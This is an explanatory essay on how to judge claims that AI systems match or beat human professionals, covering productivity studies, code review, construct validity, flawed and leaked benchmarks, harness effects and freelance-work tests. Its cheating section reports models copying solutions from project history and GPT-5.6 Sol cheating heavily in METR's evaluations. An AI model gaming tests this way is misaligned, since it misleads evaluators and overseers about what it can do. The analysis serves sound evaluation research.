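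In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with more developers and newer tools, but METR (2026) considers the results unreliable because a growing number of developers refused to take part, not wanting to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the average speed-up among those who remain will be smaller, so the new estimate is probably too low. METR thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase" (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower with coding agents*, 2026). *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) criticises posts that presented the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

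A larger study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), counted developers' pull requests at a mid-sized software company. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues normally review before merging. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The study had records for 802 developers and based its main results on the 564 who were active for at least three months. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

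Not all of that increase is due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes that affected the whole company. Their main estimate was a 1.46-fold gain at April 2026 levels of use, but the size depends on the method. Averaged over all the months since adoption, the basic method gives a gain of 42%. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who hadn't adopted yet, give 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think those two methods understate a gain that grows as people use the tools more.

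The developers don't seem to have reached the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Spending also grew. Monthly spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool by then, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Whether the total cost of a pull request fell also depends on salaries and the time spent on review, which these figures leave out.

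Human review did not keep pace with the number of pull requests. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

People spent less time reviewing each change, and it's hard to know how many more errors they missed. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones stayed flat, which counts against a sudden collapse in quality. But that measure wouldn't capture unnoticed bugs or code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude that their checks "do not show the value of the added code."

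Thin review is common in open-source projects as well. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that a person wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research on 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took people 11.8% more rounds to review than human-written code. So AI-written code seems to take more effort to review properly, and much of it gets no explicit review.

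*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a more mixed picture of AI research projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with such signs. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that it depends more on who submits the code than on AI itself. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These contributors were already getting less review than others in early 2024, before the researchers found any traces of AI-written code.

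More code doesn't necessarily mean more software either. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* A release is a version that users can install, so the number of releases is a better measure of what people want from programmers than the number of code changes.

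Bottlenecks could produce a gap of that size, because speeding up one part of the work doesn't shorten the rest. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast. The time per release falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 0.77 of what it was, so a team can put out about 30% more releases. The 36% is invented, and developers may also be putting more into each release.

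### When speed buys quality

Someone who sells a fast AI can fairly reply to much of this that speed improves quality when a computer can check an answer in a minute. The AI can keep trying until an answer passes, and nobody needs to spend 1.8 hours reviewing it.

The arithmetic supports the reply. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the AI needs 1/p attempts on average, and the expected time is (a + r)/p, where a is the time per attempt and r is the time to check it. If an AI succeeds only 5% of the time, each attempt takes three minutes and each automatic check takes one minute, it gets a correct answer after an average of 20 attempts, or 80 minutes, on a task that would take an expert seven hours. If a human reviewer instead spent 1.8 hours on each attempt, the average would be 37 hours.

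That is why repeated tries help so little in the GDPval estimates. An expert reviews every attempt, so GPT-5's gain rises only from 1.12-fold to 1.39-fold, and GPT-4o falls further behind. The break-even point is the same as for a single try. If p is below (a + r)/H, each further attempt is expected to take more time than it saves. A quicker check lowers the break-even point, to about 1% in the example with the one-minute check, compared with 26% for human review.

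Mathematics has some of the best checks. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. OpenAI reports that an internal version of GPT-5.5 helped discover a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which concern how large a network must be before a certain kind of order has to appear in it. It also reports that the proof was later verified in Lean. Such a proof is valid no matter how many failed attempts came before it. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the theorem mathematicians care about, but that is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

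Program tests can also separate speed from quality. In the scientific coding test where Opus 5.5 beat 86 of 100 expert solutions, a fast system could try many more changes within the 12-hour limit than a slow one, but the hidden tests scored only the quality of the result. Even if Opus 5.5 won because it was fast, its final program was still better than those 86 solutions by that measure.

How much repeated attempts help depends on why the AI fails. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If each attempt at each task had an independent 55.9% chance of success, Sol would have solved about 96% within four attempts, so it must have kept failing on many of the same tasks. Faster or repeated attempts may not help when an AI lacks the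 knowledge or ability for a task.

The check also has to be reliable enough for the difficulty of the task. Suppose a share f of wrong answers pass it, and all correct ones do. Among the answers that pass, the share that are correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If an AI is right half the time and a check accepts 1% of its wrong answers, about 99% of accepted answers are correct. If the AI is right only 1% of the time, about half of the answers accepted by the same check are wrong, because it has so many more wrong answers to check. More attempts don't improve that share. The tasks where an AI needs the most attempts therefore need the strictest checks, and flawed coding benchmarks show that program tests are not always strict enough.

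An AI can use its speed to improve quality by making many attempts and checking each one. This works when checking takes little effort compared with the task, the AI has a real chance of success, and wrong answers pass the check far less often than the AI gets the answer right. Much professional work has no check like that. On GDPval, the researchers' automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (71%). That makes it useful for comparing models over many tasks, but far too unreliable to pick out the one good report among 20 bad ones.

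A single job can include some work that software can check and some that needs an expert's judgment. Software can check that the figures on a tax form add up, so a fast AI can correct its own arithmetic until they do. But an accountant has to decide how the law treats an unusual payment, and if the AI produces 20 answers to that question in an hour, the accountant has to read them all.

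## Checking that the test measures the ability it names

An AI can do better work than a suitable group of people, under fair conditions, on a test that doesn't measure the ability it is named after. Psychologists have worked on this problem for decades, because nobody can directly observe a trait such as intelligence. They call such a trait a construct, and the degree to which a test measures it construct validity.

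Most people who want to practise law in the United States have to pass the bar exam, which is meant to measure legal competence. It consists largely of questions about legal rules and how they apply to invented disputes. OpenAI announced in 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version, so it matters what a pass shows about an AI.

### Four kinds of validity

A test has content validity if its tasks represent all the important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. The bar exam covers contracts, criminal law and evidence, but a candidate can pass without interviewing a client or running a case for two years.

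A test has convergent validity if its scores rise and fall with other measures that ought to be related to it. For example, people who do well on the bar exam should also tend to draft contracts that an experienced lawyer marks highly.

A test has discriminant validity if its scores don't correlate with measures that should be unrelated to them. If fast typists scored much higher on an exam than slow typists with the same knowledge, the exam would partly be measuring typing. AI benchmarks can have a similar problem with answer formats, because following a format can itself be difficult for a model. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring what Matters* that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require a specific format.

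Criterion validity is the link between scores and the outcome people care about, such as whether a lawyer's clients get sound advice. An exam could cover every branch of law and still fail to predict who will give sound advice. This kind of validity matters most to someone choosing a system. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that prediction is a core purpose of any evaluation. Universities, for example, look at applicants' test results because they expect the results to indicate who will do well after admission.

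### What a pass shows about a person and about an AI

The argument against reading too much into an AI's pass has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Among people, those who do better on the bar exam tend to do better in legal practice.
2. They do so because, in people, the abilities that the exam tests go together with others that it doesn't test, such as noticing what a client has left out.
3. An AI acquires its abilities in a different way, so it may have the tested abilities without the others.
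4. A pass is therefore weak evidence that an AI is competent in practice, until someone shows that exam scores and practical work go together in AI systems too.

A small calculation shows why the correlation matters. Suppose performance in practice, P, is the average of knowledge of legal rules, K, and practical judgement, J, with both measured in standard deviations from the average candidate:

P = (K + J) / 2

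The exam measures only K. If the correlation between K and J is 0.6, people who score 2 on K will average 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on J, which gives an expected P of 1.6. An employer who has seen only the exam result can reasonably expect a good lawyer. But the 0.6 correlation describes people, and an AI with the same K could have a J of −2, which would make its P 0, no better than the average candidate's. It could also have a J of 3 and be better than the employer would expect from its exam result.

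Lawyers disagree about how strong the link in the first premise is, but any link is enough for the argument. The second premise fits what psychologists have found about mental abilities in general. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) describes the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported model of human cognition. In this model, a general factor accounts for the correlations among broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory.

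The third premise is the easiest to dispute. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that language models can score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory, a combination that would be strange in a person. A model may also have read old exam questions during training. Still, the premise is only that an AI may have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people. Researchers study the extent of this empirically, partly with statistical models that infer capabilities from many scores. So the conclusion is only that the exam doesn't settle whether the AI would be a good lawyer.

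A good score still shows real command of the examined material. An AI that correctly answers 180 of 200 new questions about contract and evidence law can answer questions of that kind, whatever else it can't do. That may be all a lawyer needs to check a rule about hearsay. Similarly, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but they want more clarity when people interpret the scores as "logical reasoning".

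The reply is right as long as the questions are new to the AI and represent the material. Models have done significantly worse on fresh questions written to resemble GSM8K, probably because some of the originals had leaked into their training data. Even within one subject, the choice of questions can make a model look more capable than it is. AIME is a maths competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good AIME score wouldn't predict how a model handles larger numbers.

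### A review of 445 benchmarks

Many benchmarks come with no evidence of validity. Bean and colleagues used a keyword search to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189, then used a language model to screen out the clearly unsuitable ones. A team of 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522, kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

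Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Most (78.2%) defined the capability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers compared results using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, which help readers judge whether a lead is due to chance.

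The exact percentages are uncertain. Two reviewers coded a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including some in recent headlines.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

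- Define the capability.
- Measure that capability and nothing else.
- Choose tasks that represent it.
- Explain the limitations of any reused material.
- Prepare for leaked questions.
- Compare models with statistical methods.
- Analyse the errors.
- Justify the claim that the test measures the capability.

Error analysis may be the most useful of these for an outsider, because it needs only the wrong answers. A bar exam is measuring legal knowledge when an AI misses questions because it confuses two legal doctrines, but it is measuring formatting when the AI loses marks for writing "Option B" where the scoring program expects "B".

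### Testing a web of relations

Freiesleben thinks researchers should draw up a nomological network before they build a benchmark. This is a theory of how a capability relates to particular tasks and to other capabilities. They should then test that theory against real scores. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed nomological networks in 1955.

For legal competence, researchers would start by listing the tasks that make it up, such as applying a rule, drafting a contract and advising a client. They would also predict how it relates to other abilities. It should correlate with careful reading, for instance, but only weakly with mental rotation. Next, they would build a test for each task, check its content and criterion validity, and see whether it agrees with an independently built test of the same task. Finally, they would run many models through all the tests, combine the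 task results into a score for legal competence, and compare the correlations with their predictions.

If the models that do best on the bar exam turn out to be mediocre at advising clients, either one of the tests is bad or the skills that make up legal competence don't occur together in AI systems as they do in people. We can't tell which from the data alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because AI researchers are still new to this kind of validation.

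Freiesleben prefers this approach to two rivals. The psychologist Denny Borsboom defends a causal account, on which a test is valid only if the capability exists and causes the scores. That is hard to establish for a language model, since researchers who study models' internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. On Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account, validity depends on whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. Freiesleben objects that this gives little help in working out what "reasoning" means.

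Borsboom objects to networks because correlations, however large, can't establish what a test measures. Freiesleben agrees that they don't prove a cause, but points out that a real common cause would produce them, so failing the check is evidence against the capability. Another difficulty is that larger AI models trained on more data may improve at nearly everything, in which case almost any two tests will correlate across models. Researchers would then learn more from the discriminant checks than from the convergent ones.

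An employer who wants an AI for one kind of legal work needs only good evidence that the scores predict how well it does that work, not the whole network. The network matters more for a general claim, such as "better than lawyers at legal reasoning".

### Leaked and broken questions

A test based on good theory can still have faulty questions. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of programming, consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The AI gets a description of the problem and the existing code, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 and stopped using it less than two years later. It explains its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

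OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name failed. In another, the tests covered three bugs, only one of which was in the description.

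OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full 500. Many of them reject correct answers, so they tend to understate ability. If nobody could pass them fairly, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best AI score at the time was 80.9%.

Leaked answers have the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While reasoning about one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention, and recalled roughly which software version had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For some problems, all three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description. A model that has seen the answers might also be good at fixing software,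 but we can't tell how good from its score.

A reader can suspect a leak when an AI's answer includes information the AI couldn't have worked out from the question, or when its score drops on new questions of the same kind. The signs of a broken question are that strong systems keep failing it and that experts who inspect it find a correct answer wouldn't pass.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then retracted the recommendation after auditing it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review led by AI agents found 200 broken tasks among 731, and human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, while others were so lax that incomplete solutions could pass.

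The top score on SWE-bench Pro had by then risen to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That range excludes tasks that are too easy to pass, which may be why it is lower than OpenAI's estimate.

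Strict tests lower scores, while leaks and lax tests raise them. The audits don't show whether the published scores were too high or too low overall, so a narrow lead over human programmers on either benchmark would be little evidence that an AI is better at programming.

### The software around the model

A benchmark score depends on both the model and its harness. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize reports two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which doesn't favour any company's model, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the information a model keeps available as it works.

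The median person's performance counts as 100%. Astra scored almost exactly that with one harness and far below it with the other.

Both figures can be right. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize treats the score from that harness as the like-for-like figure. The other harness shows what Astra can do with software designed for the model, which is closer to what a customert might buy. Arguably, it could also be used to compare Astra with people, who remember their earlier moves without special software. But a reader who sees only "99.9%" can't tell how much of the result depends on the harness.

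The warning sign is a score that changes a lot when only the harness changes, or a report that doesn't say which harness the developer used. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes tests by Epoch AI, a research organisation, in which changing the harness moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking.

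Scores on simple question-and-answer tests vary as well. Epoch AI ran the open model GLM-4.6 through 15 companies' servers on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model scored around 80% on some servers and below 40% on others. Epoch AI found that the causes of such gaps include cut-off answers and wrongly transmitted settings. Differences this large would obscure GPT-5.4's 2.6-point lead over students on OSWorld-Verified.

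### Cheating

An AI can also get the right result without doing the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the coding test SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' recorded history of changes.

Testers who detect cheating still have to decide how to count it. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as

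p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. If METR counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 40%, which suggests a horizon below 16 hours. If METR counts it as success, the rate is 70%, which suggests a longer one. If METR discards the three cheating attempts, the rate is four out of seven, or 57%, but it rests on less data.

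In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. R&D World gives the resulting estimates:

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Attempt discarded | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As success | Over 270 hours |

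The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of the three robust. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have completed some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success overstates the model's ability, because finding a loophole isn't the skill the tasks are meant to test. The longest tasks take people about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so the two higher estimates are also far beyond the range METR tested.

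Cheating is usually visible in the record of what the model did, not in its score. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, which most readers of a benchmark result can't. OpenAI set the terms of this access, and its communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication.

### Work that passes the test but not the user

An AI may solve a sound problem without cheating and still produce a solution nobody wants. The tests in SWE-bench Verified check whether code behaves correctly, but the maintainers who decide which changes a software project accepts also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the program.

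For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed proposed changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The AI wrote 296 of the changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests. daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* lists their reasons as poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failures in the main function.

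Maintainers are not always consistent, so METR also had them review the human-written solutions that the projects had originally accepted. It then divided the AI's acceptance rate by the human one. As a hypothetical example, if maintainers accepted 70% of the human solutions and 35% of the AI's, the adjusted rate would be 50%. Without this step, some of the maintainers' ordinary pickiness would look like a weakness of the AI.

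The study is small, and the human-written solutions changed only about 17 lines of code on average, so it provides little evidence about large projects. A human contributor can also revise a rejected change and try again. But the result shows that passing this benchmark is a poor guide to whether a maintainer would accept the work as it stands.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes a similar criticism of METR's time-horizon tasks. As METR acknowledges, computers score all of them, none involves working with or against other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. This conclusion is too strong, because programming is part of some of those jobs, but the tasks do leave out much of what makes the jobs hard.

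You can see that a test doesn't measure the ability it names when the people who would use the work reject much of what the scoring accepts. A bar examiner might give full marks to an essay that identifies every relevant rule, but a client with the same dispute wants to know whether to settle.

### Hardt's case for repair

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who wrote a new book on benchmarks, thinks they are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts the usual criticisms, including that researchers exploit quirks in the data and that results often fail to carry over to the real world. He also thinks any explanation of AI progress has to account for how well benchmarks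 have worked.

He answers that rankings are more reliable than scores. In the 2010s, researchers competed on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. Others later built ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset of the same size, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. Accuracy, however, often changes between datasets, even similar ones.

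This defence gives only limited support to a claim that an AI is better than humans. The rankings that held up were between models trained on the same data. Humans learn in a completely different way, and the ImageNet results don't show that their ranking against models would hold up too. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* draws a related distinction between using a benchmark to guide progress and using it to certify that a system is ready. A test that is good enough for researchers choosing between two designs may not be enough for a law firm deciding whether to trust either.

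Hardt also thinks that language models have made rankings less stable. Many benchmarks now combine results from varied tasks, and adding weak models can change the order at the top. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tasks, and a website ranks models by their average position, so A leads. Then two weak models join, finish last on the first two tasks, and place between B and A on the third. A's positions are now 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while B's are 2, 2 and 1, an average of about 1.7, so B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed.

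Some models may also have had more practice for a test than others, because developers train them on huge amounts of text from the internet. Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same extra training on the task before testing it, like having all bar candidates take the same preparation course. That makes a comparison between models fairer, but it doesn't show how a model would do without the extra training, which is how most customers will use it.

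Marking is harder to fix. As models overtake the people who grade them, researchers increasingly use other models as judges, but these judges are biased in their own favour. Researchers can correct for some of the bias with a sample of human verdicts. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction reduces the number of human verdicts needed by no more than half. If reliable results on a set of legal essays would take 1,000 lawyers' verdicts without a model judge, they would still take at least 500 with one.

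## Finding out whether success carries over to other tasks

Even a valid, well-marked test covers only part of the work a buyer has in mind. This matters less because, to a considerable extent, AI models that do well on one kind of task also do well on others, so a good score is evidence about work that nobody tested.

### Scores that rise together

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) compared the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of puzzles and language questions. Kearns measured how similarly each pair of parts ranked the models, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.64. The figure reached 0.93 for two parts that both involve recalling details from a list. It was lowest, at 0.11, for judging statements about sport and working out who is telling the truth.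 A model that scored higher than others on one part therefore tended to score higher on the other parts too.

Statisticians describe this pattern with a common factor, a single hidden quantity that raises or lowers all the scores together. In the simplest version of Kearns's analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the 19 parts shared.

Epoch AI uses the same pattern in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale. Each model has a capability number, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The predicted score is

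score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI picks the numbers that best fit the scores it already has. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 1, a model two units stronger should score about 88%, and one two units weaker about 12%. The index works much like a chess rating, with benchmarks in place of opponents, so people can use it to compare models tested on different benchmarks. The formula would fit badly if a model's results on different benchmarks were only weakly related.

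Kearns doubts that the common factor is a general ability. Bigger models, those with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), do better on nearly everything, so the factor may largely reflect size. But size accounted for slightly less than half of the variation in the factor, and the average correlation was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size from every score, so size is a large part of the explanation but probably not all of it.

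A buyer cares more about predicting a model's score on a task it hasn't tried than about the cause. Kearns built a "structured capabilities model" for this. It assumes that an AI's size affects several separate capabilities, and that each score results from those capabilities plus some measurement error. Three capabilities mattered most. The first, which improves even in fairly small models, covers counting and simple parsing. The second covers logical steps and sarcasm. The third, found mostly in the largest models, covers keeping track of changes, such as when people keep swapping objects.

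Kearns tested the predictions by leaving out one part of the benchmark at a time and estimating each model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the models with the lowest 80% of scores on the missing part to estimate how those capabilities related to scores on it, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the main rival method and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. The advantage over the rival method could easily be chance (p = 0.637), but both methods were more accurate than size alone on all 19 parts. This is good evidence that results on some tasks help to predict results on others.

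How much they help depends on the task. The error was only 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins, which closely resemble another part of the benchmark, but 4.8 for the truth-telling puzzles. All 19 parts come from a single benchmark and have similar formats, so Kearns's results don't show that success carries over from puzzles to a job.

### Why correlated scores can hide an uneven model

A strong correlation between two tasks doesn't mean that any one model is equally good at both. Suppose three AI models and a group of lawyers take tests in summarising contracts and negotiating them:

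| | Summarising | Negotiating |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 30 |
| Model B | 80 | 20 |
| Model C | 70 | 10 |
| Lawyers | 75 | 60 |

The two tests rank the models in the same order, with a correlation of 1, but every model scores 60 points lower at negotiating than at summarising. Models A and B beat the lawyers at summarising, but all three models score at least 30 points below the lawyers at negotiating.

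This can happen because a correlation measures how far each model is above or below the average model on each test. It doesn't measure how high that average is, which determines whether the models beat people. A law firm could use the correlation to choose between the three models, since A is the best negotiator, but not to decide whether to send A instead of a lawyer. A single index has a similar limitation, because two models can have the same index value and quite different strengths.

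### Differences within one subject

It seems safer to assume that success will carry over within a subject. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues tested language models on 316 prediction tasks from 31 datasets, in fields including finance, medicine and transport. Each dataset is a table with one row per person or case, and the model had to predict one column from the others without seeing any solved examples. In a table of borrowers, for instance, one task might be to predict who has an above-average income and another to predict who owns a home.

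The researchers scored the predictions by AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a random case where the answer is yes than to a random case where it is no. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Many datasets had some tasks on which GPT-4o-mini scored above 0.9 and others on which it did worse than guessing. Differences between tasks on the same dataset made up 81% of the variation in its scores, so a good result on one task was weak evidence that the model would do well on another task from that dataset.

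Some of that variation has nothing to do with the model, because some columns are hard for anyone to predict from the rest. To adjust for this, Ren and colleagues divided each score by the score of a conventional statistical program that had learned from the correct answers. The share of variation within datasets then fell to about 47%. By this measure, the model does seem better at some subjects than others. But the raw scores are still what matter to a bank that relies on the predictions, since a poor prediction is no more useful when the task was hard.

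GPT-4o-mini came out in 2024 and was small for its time, so the exact percentages may not apply to current models. But the tasks that were hard for it also tended to be hard for Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. Difficulty was more similar between these two models than between either model and the statistical program. One model's failures can give some warning about another's.

### Freelance projects

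The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI success carries over to paid work. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed on the marketplace Upwork. They include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, audio, data analysis and web apps. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, the median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and evaluators compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The AI succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

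*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported in October 2025 that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the freelance projects, or six of them. AI was already doing far better on GDPval, the other comparison with professionals' work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, gives GPT-5.2 a score of 71% on GDPval, counting ties as successes. The same model scored 2.5% on the freelance projects at a lower reasoning setting.

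Most GDPval tasks involve producing documents and spreadsheets, while the freelance projects more often involve images, video and 3D models, and took people about four times as long on average. Someone who concluded from GDPval that AI could match professionals in general would have been badly wrong about animated advertisements.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the best score to 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both give the best score as 16.1%. The Decoder reports that the evaluators could assess only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to Fable 5, and that the score would be 14.6% if the model failed all the others.

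Those two percentages fit 35 successes out of 218 projects and out of 240, and the 15.8% fits 38 out of 240. Most likely, the evaluators later assessed the remaining 22 projects and Fable 5 passed three of them. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Opus 5.5, so the best current system could well score higher.

### How much of the rise is due to better models

With 240 projects, the 95% interval around 15.8% extends about 4.6 points either way. The rise from 2.5% is therefore far too large to be luck, but some of it comes from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software preinstalled. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a separate critic agent that reviewed their work and sent it back for revision. The budget per project had also grown from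 $30 to $50, or to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

More time and software can't explain the whole rise. Opus 4.5 already had a much longer time limit and more software than the first agents, but scored only about 4%. Fable 5 also scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same round of testing, though with the larger budget.

A freelancer who tried Fable 5 on every project would still usually have to redo the work. By the break-even rule from the discussion of review time, trying the AI first saves time only if checking its work takes less than about 16% of the time a person would need to do the project, which is 1.8 hours for the median project. Like the earlier calculation, this one ignores failed work that the freelancer could repair.

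The AI's score is also lower than it would be in a fair contest, because the freelancers' work had already been accepted professionally and the benchmark's makers had removed projects of poor quality. If a second freelancer of equal skill did the same projects, evaluators would sometimes prefer the original work. The human score to compare with 15.8% is therefore below 100%, though presumably still far above the AI's.

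Evaluators reportedly agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but agreement is easy when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of the projects would agree about 94% of the time without any common standard. The high figure is therefore good evidence that most of the work was clearly unacceptable, but weak evidence that evaluators agreed about the few projects that passed.

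Scale AI's conclusion at launch, that the data did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation, was a fair reading of a 2.5% success rate. But the rate rose sixfold in about eight months, so that conclusion is a poor guide to the next few years. The rate is still too low to hand over whole projects without checking them, but it is rising so quickly that the test is worth repeating before deciding that the AI still can't do them.

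### Easy jobs that fail and long jobs that succeed

METR's time horizons summarise a model by the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. This works well in areas such as coding, where tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI. But on the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety found that AI success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human working time increased. Agents fail at some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, yet take minutes to finish some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours. Predicting which freelance jobs an AI could do from its coding time horizon would therefore often give the wrong answer.

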